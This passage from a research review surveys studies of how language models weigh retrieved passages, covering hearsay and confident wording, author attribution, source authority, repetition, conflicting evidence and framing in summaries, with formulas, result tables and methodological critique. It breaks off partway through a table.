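Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, measured changes in belief directly, on newer models. Each test had a short description of a scene, a statement about it, and a new sentence that made the statement more or less likely. If people are carrying umbrellas on a wet street, for example, it has probably rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes that less likely. The model estimated the statement's probability without the new sentence and, in a separate call, with it. The new sentence followed either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Jhang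 scored the change as

s = d · (p₁ − p₀)

where p₀ and p₁ are the two probabilities and d is +1 if the new sentence should raise the probability and −1 if it should lower it.

In 15 combinations of model and settings, the "learned" version moved the probability in the right direction by 16.1 to 28.9 points on average. The "someone said" version moved it by less in 13 of them, with differences of 2.0 to 8.9 points. These are the average changes for four of the models:

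| Model | Opposing sentence, "learned" | Opposing, "someone said" | Supporting sentence, "learned" | Supporting, "someone said" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −24.7 | −16.5 | +25.9 | +23.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −18.6 | −13.9 | +25.4 | +24.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high effort) | −28.7 | −23.5 | +27.9 | +24.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −17.3 | −17.2 | +17.8 | +16.1 |

GPT-6.1 Sol gave a sentence about a fifth less weight when it was presented as hearsay than when it was presented as "something you learned", and a third less when the sentence counted against the statement. Some discount is reasonable, because an unnamed person may be wrong, while "something you learned" implies that the fact is settled. Nobody knows whether the discount is the right size, because the human annotators recorded only whether each sentence should count for or against the statement. A retrieved passage is closer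 to hearsay, because everything on a web page is something that someone has said.

Hearsay also made more answers move the wrong way, with the share rising from 9.2 to 11.7 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol. Jhang interprets this as hearsay changing the direction of the model's reasoning, as well as reducing the weight it gives the passage. Some of the increase may be variation between reruns, which can reverse a small movement more easily than a large one.

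### Confident wording in people and models

The word "definitely" seems to persuade people more than it persuades models. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used posts from a Reddit forum where people share an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and mark any reply that changes their mind. The study paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, then played the original poster and judged whether each reply had changed the poster's view.

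Chen and colleagues counted definitive words, such as "certainly" and "nothing", and estimated how the count related to persuasion, allowing for features such as the reply's length and links. The odds ratio was 1.067 for people, which was statistically significant, and 1.014 for models, which was not. The effect was small even for people, since a one-unit increase in the measure would raise a 50 percent chance of persuasion to about 51.6 percent. The study did not test whether the two ratios differed, and the fact that only one was significant doesn't establish that they did.

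The human figure also does not show that confident words caused the persuasion, because someone who writes "certainly" may also know the subject better or have a stronger argument. The people and the models had different tasks, too. The people were reporting a change in an opinion they held, while the models were imagining one, and the models' verdicts matched the people's only slightly better than chance. All eight models judged replies persuasive less often when asked to predict the person's reaction as an outside observer.

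These differences are large enough to explain a disagreement between people and models, if there is one. Neither this study nor that of Du and colleagues found a significant effect of strong certainty on models, although one used opinions and the other used false facts.

An older experiment, *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, 2023), inserted 50 phrases such as "I'm sure it's" and "I think it's" into questions. Phrases of high certainty lowered accuracy by 7 percent compared with phrases of low certainty, while naming a source, as in "Wikipedia says it's", helped. On question-and-answer sites in a popular training dataset, expressions of uncertainty tended to appear in answers and expressions of certainty in questions. The models may therefore have been imitating patterns of language without judging how reliable the speaker was.

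It is defensible for a model to ignore "definitely" while responding to "might". A hedge usually makes a claim less forceful, so a writer who includes one probably has a reason, such as a small trial. Adding "definitely" has no such drawback, and people who are wrong often do it. By Sher and McKenzie's argument, wording is evidence for a claim only if writers use it more often when the claim is true. On the open web, that is more plausible for a missing hedge than for an added "definitely".

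### The same text under another author's name

A language model can judge the same text differently depending on who is said to have written it. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral write 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, from lockdowns to the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, giving 192,000 ratings. One condition named no author. The others attributed the statement to a person, to a person from France, China or the United States, to an unnamed language model, or to one of the four models.

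When no source was named, average agreement with the statements was above 90 percent for every pairing of writer and rater. Labeling the statements as written by "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. Across all topics combined, DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest drop, at 6.2 points. On politics and international relations, the label lowered DeepSeek's agreement by 24.4 points and Grok 2's by 14.2. The drops for Mistral (4.5) and o3-mini (2.6) were smaller, and Mistral's was not significant. On the war in Gaza, however, the label slightly raised DeepSeek's agreement.

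In one case DeepSeek gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85 percent when the author was "a person" and 0 percent when the author was "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. That is a poor reason to reject an argument. When a view is surprising given the speaker's nationality, people usually infer that the speaker holds it sincerely, which if anything counts in its favour.

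An author's identity can matter when a reader has to rely on the author's word, as with the figures for lartovane. But these statements were mostly arguments and opinions, which a model could assess from the text alone. The experiment shows bias in judging a text, but not whether the same models would answer a factual question differently if a retrieved page had a Chinese author.

### Authority and strength of evidence

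When a claim's truth is hard to check, its source deserves more weight. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two Claude models (Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra). They gave each model multiple-choice questions that it could already answer and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. The sentence attributed that answer to the user, a friend, an expert, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool. The models followed apparently credible sources far more often than the user, and the user more often than an unqualified third party. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a higher accuracy rate (20, 50 or 90 percent).

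Shapira and colleagues argue that one should judge such a change by the support available at the time, and not by whether the new answer is correct. A calculation shows why. Suppose a question has ten options, and a source picks the right one with probability r and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other nine. When it endorses option B, the odds of B against the model's own answer should rise by a factor of

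r ÷ [(1 − r) / 9]

When a source gives B as the answer, the odds of B against the model's own answer should rise by a factor of 81 if the source is right 90 percent of the time, 9 if it is right half the time, and 2.25 if it is right 20 percent of the time. A model that had considered its own answer 50 times as likely as B should therefore switch to B for the first source but not for the other two. So a model can reason well and still adopt a wrong answer from a reliable source.

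The models differed greatly in how readily they changed their answers. In a test that also included corrections of wrong answers, Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78 percent of the time and a more credible source's suggestion 98 percent of the time, compared with 21 and 27 percent for Opus 5. Instructions that made models defer less to users also made them defer less to good sources, so a system that resists bad passages may also resist useful ones.

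A model can also identify the better source without using that information to choose an answer. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) had models choose between two conflicting reports. GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B could both almost always identify the source with the better record, but swapping the sources' records completely reversed GPT-6 Sol's choices and left Qwen's unchanged.

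In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) varied the prestige of a source and the strength of its evidence independently. They had Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.3 70B, Grok-3 and GPT-4o rate their agreement with 12 health claims on a seven-point scale. Each model then wrote a claim that contradicted its own position, and read it back with one of four sources and one of four kinds of evidence. The sources ranged from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization (WHO), and the evidence from a 24-person pilot study to a large randomised trial.

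They measured persuasion with an index:

trust elasticity = d · (s₁ − s₀) / (a · e)

Here s₀ and s₁ are the ratings before and after, a and e are the levels of authority and evidence, each from 1 to 4, and d makes the result positive when the model moves towards the opposing claim. The index was close to zero for clearly false claims, such as that 5G networks damage DNA, and mostly higher for exaggerated or overly absolute ones, such as that static stretching has no benefit before exercise.

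Dividing by a · e makes these figures easy to misread, because a two-point move counts as 2 when a Reddit user cites the pilot study but as 0.125 when the WHO cites the trial. An average near zero can therefore hide real movement in response to the strongest sources.

In most of the cases that the study's appendix calls "backfire", meaning that authority moved a model away from the opposing claim, the model was actually accepting that claim. It began by agreeing with the original statement, and its agreement fell as the source became more authoritative. In the most extreme case, Llama's rating of the stretching claim moved six points, from one end of the seven-point scale to the other, after the Reddit user cited the pilot study. Llama was therefore completely persuaded by the weakest source and the weakest evidence.

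The average index was negative, indicating a move away from the opposing claim, in only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and claim, and the largest such move was −0.16. The main text accordingly reports no consistent backfire. The study is poor evidence that authority pushes models away from the opposing claim.

Qi and Lerman give better evidence that prestige can make up for weak research. They compared high-authority and low-authority sources that cited the two weaker kinds of study. Averaged over the 12 claims, the more prestigious source moved GPT-4o further in about 75 percent of comparisons, and Llama in about 34 percent. Llama's lower figure doesn't necessarily show better judgement, because if a Reddit user's claim has already moved its answer as far as possible, the same claim from the WHO can't move it further. Giving the WHO some extra credit is reasonable, since it presumably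 checks what it cites, but a pilot study with no control group isn't strong evidence even when the WHO cites it.

### Emotional tone

A sad or angry tone is not evidence of whether a trial measured its outcome correctly, so tone alone should not change a factual answer. It might be relevant if it showed that the writer had a stake in the matter, but then the stake would be the reason for caution.

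The evidence on models is thin, partly because most retrieval benchmarks draw on Wikipedia or similarly neutral text, as *Reading with Intent* (2025) points out. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) reports mostly small changes in accuracy when an emotional sentence from the user came before a question, with the clearest effects on questions about social situations. *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026) is closer to retrieval because it pairs miserable or cheerful passages with neutral questions, such as what Faust studied.

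Two of the studies above report different results for emotional wording, but they tested different kinds. Du and colleagues list emotional appeals among the more persuasive wordings. Their emotional sentences were demands to accept a fact, such as "Just accept the goddamn truth", and resembled the commands that also worked well. In the Reddit data, the replies that relied only on emotion appealed to empathy or a sense of identity. They persuaded people 42 percent of the time and models 24 percent, and made up only about 1 percent of all replies.

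Changing a passage's tone without changing its facts is also difficult. De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, used a model to reword thousands of claims in emotional, sensational and other styles. One of their sample claims is that the guitarist Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas. The emotional version calls Texas the birthplace of a "legendary" guitarist and leaves out Dallas. If a model then couldn't name the city, the cause would be the missing fact rather than the emotional tone. In a test with people, the styles affected how often participants accepted false claims but had no reliable effect on how often they accepted true ones. The researchers had trained the project's models to be more easily swayed, so results from those models can't show how ordinary models behave.

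### Closer to a retrieved passage

*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on science questions with a supporting text that always contained the correct answer. Some texts were attributed to a reputable source and others to an anonymous post or an individual. The models stated higher confidence with the reputable source, as they should, but their answers were slightly less accurate. A model wrote the two kinds of text separately, so they may have differed in more than the source. Still, the result shows that a source can affect a model's confidence and accuracy differently, and a test that scores only accuracy would miss the effect on confidence.

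*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) comes closest to a full retrieval test. It examines systems that search over many steps and write a report. Across six combinations of software and model, the systems adopted a false conclusion 61.0 percent of the time when the misleading material came from a high-authority source, 57.7 for medium authority and 46.2 for low. Format made a larger difference, with rates of 61.0 percent for material presented as a research paper, 53.0 for a blog, 44.0 for a news article and 37.5 for a social media post.

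Trusting papers more than posts is generally sensible, because a real paper has usually passed some checks. But a paper's layout is easy to copy without passing any, so a system could check that the paper exists before trusting the passage more.

The effects in the single-sentence experiments may be weaker or stronger in an ordinary RAG system, where the model is often instructed to answer only from the documents. Under such an instruction, the models Jeripity Venkata tested almost always adopted even a false claim, so a hedge or a named source could do little to change which answer the model gives. They would mainly affect how confidently the model states the answer and whether it repeats the "may" and the name of the source, which some public search tools may drop.

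## Conflicting evidence and which passage the answer follows

An instruction to answer only from the documents is little help when the documents disagree. Suppose a search about lartovane returns one page saying that the drug lowered the risk of stroke and another saying that it made no difference. A careful reader would ask which trial was larger and whether both studied the same kind of patient, and might conclude that nobody knows yet. A model that has to answer "yes" or "no" will give an answer that matches one of the pages, and experimenters can look for the reason by changing one page at a time.

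### Win rates on contested questions

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, built ConflictingQA, an early test of this kind. They had GPT-4 write yes-or-no questions on which websites disagree, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They searched Google for statements of both answers and kept the most relevant passage from each page. Two models had to agree on which answer a page supported. The version for LLaMA-2 Chat has 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs, averaging 365 words each.

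The model under test read two paragraphs with opposite answers and had to reply "yes" or "no" using only those texts. For a paragraph p that supports "yes" on question q, the win rate is

WR(p, q) = (1/|N|) Σ 1[f(p, p′, q) = yes]

Here N is the set of paragraphs supporting "no", p′ is one of them, and f is the model's answer. Wan and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and required at least five opposing paragraphs for each one. A win rate of 0.8 means the model's answer agreed with the paragraph in 80 percent of its pairings.

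The tests covered five models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude Instant. A paragraph's win rate was unrelated to its readability or range of vocabulary. It was related to the paragraph's similarity to the question for every model except GPT-4, but the GPT-4 analysis had only 38 paragraphs, compared with 242 to 334 for the others.

Wan and colleagues next edited the "yes" paragraphs and compared each edit with a harmless one, adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end. The win rate rose substantially when they added a line at the top stating that the text was about the question, followed by the question itself. Adding scientific references or extra information, or making the tone more objective, made no difference or lowered the win rate. They concluded that models rely too much on relevance and largely ignore features that people use to judge credibility.

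The edits don't fully support that conclusion. A model added the references without being given any sources to cite, so it probably invented many of them, and giving them no weight was not a mistake. The objective rewrites could also weaken a passage's argument. One original passage described landline phones as "probably more secure than a cell phone" and advised readers to use one to check strange requests. The rewrite hedged the comparison with "may" and left out the advice. Nobody gave these pairs to human readers, so the comparison with people rests on older studies of how people judge websites.

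The line stating the question is a cleaner edit because it adds no evidence. But Wan and colleagues edited only the "yes" paragraphs, so a higher win rate means more "yes" answers. Repeating the question might have pushed the models towards "yes" whichever paragraph it appeared in. Adding the same line to the "no" paragraphs would have tested this.

Some of the pages that disagree in ConflictingQA don't contradict each other, because they are about different things. On whether coral snakes live in Africa, one page covers the Old World species and another covers the range of coral snakes in the southern United States. On a question about sweeteners and diabetics, one page discusses erythritol and the other xylitol. A good answer would explain the difference, but the test didn't allow answers that did.

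Wan and colleagues also asked the models to rate the credibility of single paragraphs from one to five. The ratings had little relation to the win rates, so they are a poor way to predict which paragraph a model's answer will follow.

### Machine-written and human-written passages

If models favour text that closely matches the question, they may also favour text that another model wrote to answer it. Two studies from 2024 seem to conflict on whether they do.

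*Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) reports a strong preference for machine-written passages. The researchers gave each model a question with two passages of about 100 words, the top search result from Wikipedia and one that a model had written to answer the question. They kept only the questions on which exactly one passage had led the model to the correct answer. To measure which passage the model followed, they used

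DiffGR = (g − r) / (g + r)

where g is the share of answers matching the one from the generated passage and r the share matching the one from the retrieved passage. The value is 1 if the model always follows the generated passage and −1 if it always follows the retrieved one.

GPT-4 was given a generated passage and a retrieved passage together for Natural Questions items that it had answered correctly from only one of the two when shown each separately. It was right 91.3 percent of the time when that was the generated passage and 17.7 percent of the time when it was the retrieved one.

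The model's preference for the generated passage did less harm than the second figure suggests, because the generated passage was correct in 1,120 of GPT-4's conflicts and the retrieved passage in 763. Always following the generated passage would have been correct 59 percent of the time. GPT-4 was right about 61 percent of the time, so it was barely better than that rule at telling which passage was correct.

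Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) found that models showed no general preference for machine-written text when answering factual questions (*LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*). Their main machine-written passages were paraphrases of the human-written ones.

| | *Blinded by Generated Contexts* | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written passage | Written from scratch to answer the question | Reworded from the human passage |
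| Human-written passage | Top Wikipedia result, cut to a fixed length | Passage supplied with the question |
| Models | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and 13B | GPT-3.5, Llama 2 70B |
| How the researchers identified the passage used | By the answer given | By the answer given, or by asking the model if both passages had the same answer |
| Result | Strong preference for machine-written text | No general preference |

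Asking the model which passage it used gives weak evidence, because stated ratings matched behaviour poorly in ConflictingQA. Trials in which one passage had the true answer and the other a false one are a better test. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 chose the true answer 70.3 percent of the time when it was in the human-written passage and 70.9 percent when it was in the machine-written one. For Llama 2, the figures were 81.4 and 81.0 percent. If the models preferred machine-written text, they would have chosen the true answer more often when it was in the machine-written passage.

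Chen and colleagues also tested passages that a model had written from a question and its answer. GPT-3.5 preferred these 86 percent of the time on Natural Questions and 75 percent on MS MARCO, though the test used only 100 passages. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* used a similar design and found a similar result. GPT-3.5 therefore seems to favour text written to answer the question, whether or not a machine wrote it. If so, a human-written FAQ page should have the same advantage.

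The explanation doesn't account for every result. Llama 2 70B showed no consistent preference for passages written from the answer (38 and 57 percent). When both passages were false, GPT-3.5 chose its own over the human one about 64 percent of the time. When Llama 2 rated passages for relevance, as a model might when re-sorting search results, it still gave the machine-written versions higher scores.

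*Blinded by Generated Contexts* examines possible causes of models' preference for generated passages over retrieved ones. Agreement with the model's memory was not the main cause, because the preference persisted when the model's closed-book answer matched neither passage. Similarity to the question was a more likely cause. On the TriviaQA items where the generated passage was wrong, it had about twice as much word overlap with the question as the retrieved passage did. The preference was generally stronger where this gap was larger.

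The third cause was that the generated passages were more complete. A generated passage usually comes to a natural end, while the retrieved passages had been cut at a fixed length. When the researchers cut the generated passages in the same way, Llama 2 13B's DiffGR on Natural Questions fell from 0.61 to 0.22, which means that the generated passage's share of the answers matching either passage fell from about 80 to 61 percent. The point at which software splits a document can therefore affect which document the answer follows.

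### Repeating and rewording a claim

A passage can also conflict with what the model learned in training. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, tested whether the outcome depends on how firmly the model holds its own answer and how the passage presents the opposing one. They asked each question in seven paraphrases without any passage, grouped the matching answers, and calculated memory strength as

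S = Σ (nᵢ/7) · log(nᵢ/7)

where nᵢ is the number of answers in group i. If all seven answers agree, S is 0, the maximum. If six agree and one differs, it is about −0.41, and if all seven differ, about −1.95.

They then created an opposing answer, usually by swapping a name or number, and wrote evidence for it. Direct evidence only stated the opposing answer, while indirect evidence added details, such as the title and date of a series' first episode. The model chose between its own answer, the opposing answer and "uncertain". The table gives the percentage of Natural Questions items on which it kept its own answer.

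| Evidence for the opposing answer | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Llama 3.2 3B | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct sentence | 50.0 | 19.5 | 26.4 | 2.0 |
| The same sentence three times | 17.3 | 22.1 | 11.8 | 0.3 |
| The sentence and two paraphrases | 11.3 | 9.6 | 9.4 | 0.3 |
| Three sentences of indirect evidence | 39.9 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 3.7 |

All six models in the study kept their own answer more often when memory strength was high. Claude 3.5 rarely insisted on its answer, but it chose "uncertain" 41.6 percent of the time when it saw one direct sentence and 6.7 percent of the time when it also saw two paraphrases of that sentence.

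Li and colleagues emphasise that paraphrases work better than exact repetition. Exact repetition had no useful effect on ChatGPT, while two paraphrases halved the share of answers it kept. But for GPT-4, most of the change came from repetition alone. Three copies of the sentence cut the share by 33 points, and varying the wording cut it by another 6. Length can't explain GPT-4's change, because three sentences of indirect evidence changed its answers much less.

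Li and colleagues treat a switch to the opposing answer as success because RAG is partly meant to correct outdated information that models have memorized. But they created the opposing answer by altering the model's own, so the switch was an error whenever the model had been right. The paraphrases also added no evidence, since they reworded a single claim and were not independent accounts, whose agreement would have given it considerable support.

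GPT-4 resisted a single sentence, but the newer models that Jeripity Venkata tested almost always adopted a false claim. Li and colleagues listed the model's own answer among the options, which may have made that answer easier to keep.

### Named sources against repetition

The same question arises when two passages contradict each other and one is repeated. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested the effects of repetition and source credibility together in *Whose Facts Win?*. Their model had to choose between two sources, whereas earlier experiments had changed the author's name on a single text.

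Each test showed two tables about an invented person, building or company. The tables differed in one fact, such as a date of birth, and came from made-up government agencies, newspapers, individuals or social media users. The invented facts kept the models from using their memories, and the tables removed differences in prose style. For 13 open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, the researchers calculated

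SP = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

where P is the probability that the model chooses the fact in table A. They showed every pair in both orders.

All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one without. Eleven preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual, and the overall ranking was government first, then newspapers. This ranking is a sensible default for a date of birth, which a civil registry should know. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, though a follower count is much weaker evidence.

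Schuster and colleagues then set one government table against a claim from social media and repeated the social media claim in different ways.

| Evidence from social media | Average change in preference (points) |
|---|---|
| The same table twice, from two users | 33.9 |
| One table naming both users | 6.2 |
| The same table twice, from one user | 30.0 |

When the social media table appeared twice, every model switched to it, even if both copies came from one user. When a single copy carried both users' names, the models still preferred the government's version. Repeating the text therefore had far more influence than adding a second supporter. A model might reasonably give some weight to a second user, but repeating one user's claim adds no support for it.

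Telling the models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Schuster and colleagues therefore trained Gemma 3 4B to respond to repeated tables as the untrained model had responded to unrepeated ones. Training minimised

L = 0.2 · D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 · D(teacher, student with repetition)

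The teacher is the original model reading the unrepeated tables, the student is the copy being trained, and D measures how much their answer probabilities differ. The small first term keeps the student's ordinary source preferences from drifting.

They combined this training with a prompt to consider credibility. In tests of government sources against tables with no source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.6 points, a drop of 79.2 percent. The model kept 72.5 percent of its original preference for the government source. Training had used only newspapers and individuals as sources, so the improvement carried over to new kinds of source.

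The remedy still needs to be tested on ordinary prose. Websites often reword what they copy, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that reworded copies may be more persuasive than exact ones. Removing duplicates before they reach the model would be simpler, but software would have to distinguish ten copies of one press release from ten independent reports.

### Whether the effects hold for real search results

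Most of these experiments used passages written or altered for the experiment. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) compares two such collections, CounterFact and ConflictQA (not the same as ConflictingQA), with real search results. The paper's own collection, DRUID, pairs 1,329 claims from fact-checking sites with 5,490 pieces of evidence, most of them found through Google and Bing. Paid annotators judged whether each piece supported or refuted the claim.

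About half of the automatically retrieved evidence took no clear side or was insufficient to settle the claim. Synthetic collections leave such passages out. Conflicts with the model's memory were also less common in DRUID than in synthetic collections. Llama 3.1 8B's closed-book verdict contradicted 58.1 percent of the supporting evidence in DRUID, compared with 97.4 percent of the supporting evidence in CounterFact and 71.2 percent of the refuting evidence in ConflictQA. The DRUID figure is probably still higher than it would be for ordinary searches, because fact-checkers choose disputed claims.

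To measure how much a passage changed the model's verdict, Hagström and colleagues first rescaled the change in the probability of each possible verdict (true, false or none):

Δ = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − P₀) if the probability rose, and (P₁ − P₀) / P₀ if it fell

P₀ is the probability of a verdict without the passage, and P₁ is the probability with it. A rise from 0.2 to 0.6 gives a value of 0.5, because the probability rose by half of the possible 0.8. The ACU score averages the values for the three verdicts after reversing the sign for the two that the passage doesn't support. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative score means that the model moved away from the passage's position.

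Refuting passages often produced negative scores in the synthetic collections, but real ones rarely did. The idea that models shift away from contrary evidence may therefore result largely from artificial test material. Real supporting passages also had less influence than synthetic ones.

For Llama, no single feature of the DRUID passages was strongly related to the score. References to outside sources mattered little, as Wan and colleagues also found. Similarity to the claim also mattered little, which seems to contradict their results. Passages from fact-checking sites had more influence when they refuted a claim, perhaps because such articles address the claim directly and contain several arguments.

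The results on similarity conflict less than they appear to. DRUID contains only the passages that a re-ranking model placed highest for each claim, so most were already relevant, and their similarity varied too little to explain much. Hagström and colleagues also showed the model one passage at a time. Similarity could have little effect on whether a model accepts a single passage but still determine which of two competing passages it follows. Their study covers only Llama 3.1 8B and the older Pythia 6.9B, and its correlations can't establish causes. It gives good reason to distrust the size of effects measured on synthetic text, but it doesn't test the effects of repetition or competing sources on real pages.

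### How far arguments move a stance

Some contested questions have no factual answer. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) uses 107 such issues from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, ranging from gun control to whether golf is a sport, along with 1,015 arguments written by people. It tests nine models with no arguments, arguments for one side only, a three-to-one majority of arguments for one side, and equal numbers for both sides. Five models were tested on all the issues, and the other four on the ten issues where those five disagreed most.

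Some researchers criticise ConflictingQA because the wording of its questions may itself bias the answers. In their own test, they had a model rewrite each question as a neutral choice between two positions. For example, "Is a vegetarian diet better for us and society?" became a choice between "beneficial" and "not beneficial". They used six neutral templates and ran each one 15 times.

A slanted question affects every paragraph on that question, so the criticism matters less for comparisons between those paragraphs than for the line that repeated the question at the top of a page. Even with neutral wording, the five models leaned towards the "pro" side on 58 to 79 percent of the issues before seeing any arguments. An edit tested only on "yes" paragraphs could have benefited from a similar tendency.

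The supplied arguments often changed the models' positions. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues, but it supported removal every time when given only arguments in favour and opposed it 97.2 percent of the time when given only arguments against. Adding a single dissenting argument could also change a model's answer. Llama 3.1 405B always gave a negative verdict on the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, after reading only arguments against it, but did so just 6.7 percent of the time when one argument in favour was added.

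To summarise each model, Triedman and Shmatikov calculated an open-mindedness score for every issue and averaged the results:

score = (100 / 9) · Σ w · |p − p₀| · 1[the majority stance flipped]

Here p₀ and p are the shares of "pro" answers before and after the model reads the arguments. The weight w is 3 for balanced arguments, 2 for a three-to-one majority and 1 for one-sided arguments. Scores on the full set ranged from 5.2 for Llama 3.1 405B to 7.1 for Claude Opus 4. Grok 3 scored highest on the ten most disputed issues, at 10.6.

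These scores are far below the maximum of 100, but a model could reach 100 only by abandoning its position even when every argument supported it. A model would score about 33 if it always started on one side, switched whenever most of the arguments opposed it, and kept its position when they were balanced. Many issues also produced no flip because the models had strong starting positions. In 39 percent of model-issue combinations, at least 95 percent of the answers given without arguments were on one side.

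Claude Opus 4 often declined to take a position when it had no arguments to read, including 83.3 percent of the time on gun control. When the input contained any arguments, even balanced ones, it stopped declining. Testing a model's neutrality without retrieval may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves in a search product. Triedman and Shmatikov take no view on how open-minded a model should be, but someone who asks about a disputed law and gets a firm verdict should at least know that one more search result might have reversed it.

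### Whether the answer mentions the disagreement

Every test described so far forced a choice or scored which side the model took. Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, checked whether models would mention both answers. They inserted two contradictory sentences into collections of real news articles. For example, the original singer of an invented band might be John Delcroft in one sentence and John Ashwren in the other. They then asked 12 models who the singer was.

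With about 1,000 words of news, GPT-5.2 gave a single name in all 2,400 trials. With about 25,000 words, it gave both names 13 times. None of the other models gave both names in more than 1 percent of trials. The prompt included an instruction to give "only the full name", which discourages explanation, but the models still didn't mention most of the conflicts when that instruction was removed. The tests also used the lowest setting for reasoning effort, so the models might do better with more reasoning.

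The two sentences were often in different languages, and Östling and Kurfalı swapped the languages to see whether the answer would change. Most models rejected the name in the Russian sentence more often than chance would explain. Several favoured Chinese, and models generally tended to favour the language of the question. The language of a news report is not evidence of who sang in a band, and translating the report does not change the facts it states.

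Longer answers leave more room to acknowledge a conflict. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, split an answer into separate claims and had a model label every source document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each one. Their count score is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts. Their ratio score averages the following quantity over all claims:

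contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents)

A claim that three documents support and one contradicts scores 0.25. Lower scores are better on both measures. The labelling is fairly reliable, since Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly identified whether the documents conflicted in 93 percent of 2,293 test cases.

Liu and colleagues gave three models the conflicting pages from 100 ConflictingQA questions and asked for three-paragraph reports on the main subject. About half of the claims had documents on both sides, with count scores of 0.51 for GPT-5.4 Mini, 0.53 for GPT-5.4 Nano and 0.54 for Qwen3 32B. Detailed instructions to hedge, attribute claims and point out disagreements hardly helped, with scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.56 respectively.

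A report can present both sides of a disagreement and still have its claims counted as conflicted, so this result doesn't mean that half of the claims hid a disagreement. The sentence "Some experts think cats understand human emotions, but others doubt it" scores well because documents on either side support part of it. If a report instead credits each view to its source in a separate sentence, the method can count both sentences as one-sided, conflicted claims. The instructions requested this kind of attribution, so Liu and colleagues raise the possibility that the reports improved in a way that lowered their scores.

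The score was more useful as feedback. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the researchers had models answer from search results, told them which claims had conflicting evidence, and asked them to answer again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 89.0 percent, compared with 86.8 percent when the prompt only encouraged it to pay attention to the evidence. Among the questions with detected conflicts, it corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of 171 right answers to wrong ones.

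In one failure that Liu and colleagues describe, the model was asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore. It first answered correctly that only importing and selling gum are illegal. After the feedback, it switched to the wrong answer, citing several apparently authoritative pages that said chewing gum is itself an offence.

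## Whether summaries keep the framing of their sources

An answer can use the facts in a passage without copying its tone. Suppose a news article contains the sentence "In a landmark five-year trial, lartovane slashed adults' risk of stroke from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000." The figures are the same as before, but "landmark" and "slashed" make the result sound more impressive. A model that summarises the article can handle that slant in four ways.

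| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Copies the source's words | "Lartovane slashed adults' risk of stroke from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000." |
| Keeps the slant in new words | "The breakthrough drug cut strokes dramatically, from 2 per 1,000 people to just 1." |
| Neutralises the slant | "Lartovane lowered adults' risk of stroke from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000." |
| Adds a slant of its own | "Lartovane barely lowered adults' risk of stroke, from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000." |

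The neutral sentence is the best of these for someone who wants to know how well the drug works. It would be a poor answer for someone who asked how the press had covered the trial, because they would want to know that the coverage said "slashed".

Most of the evidence on these outcomes comes from summaries, which are long enough to have a tone.

### Sentiment before and after summarising

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four small or older models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from NPR and CNN. GPT-4o mini then labelled the framing of each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The framing-change rate is

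φ = (1/n) Σ 1[f_source ≠ f_summary]

where f is the label and n the number of texts. For reviews, the rate was between 14.5 and 16 percent for three of the models and 34.5 percent for the fourth, Phi-3-mini. The table groups the changes by direction, with "reversed" covering switches between positive and negative.

| Model | Source | Towards neutral (%) | Away from neutral (%) | Reversed (%) | All changes (%) |
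|---|---|---|---|---|---|
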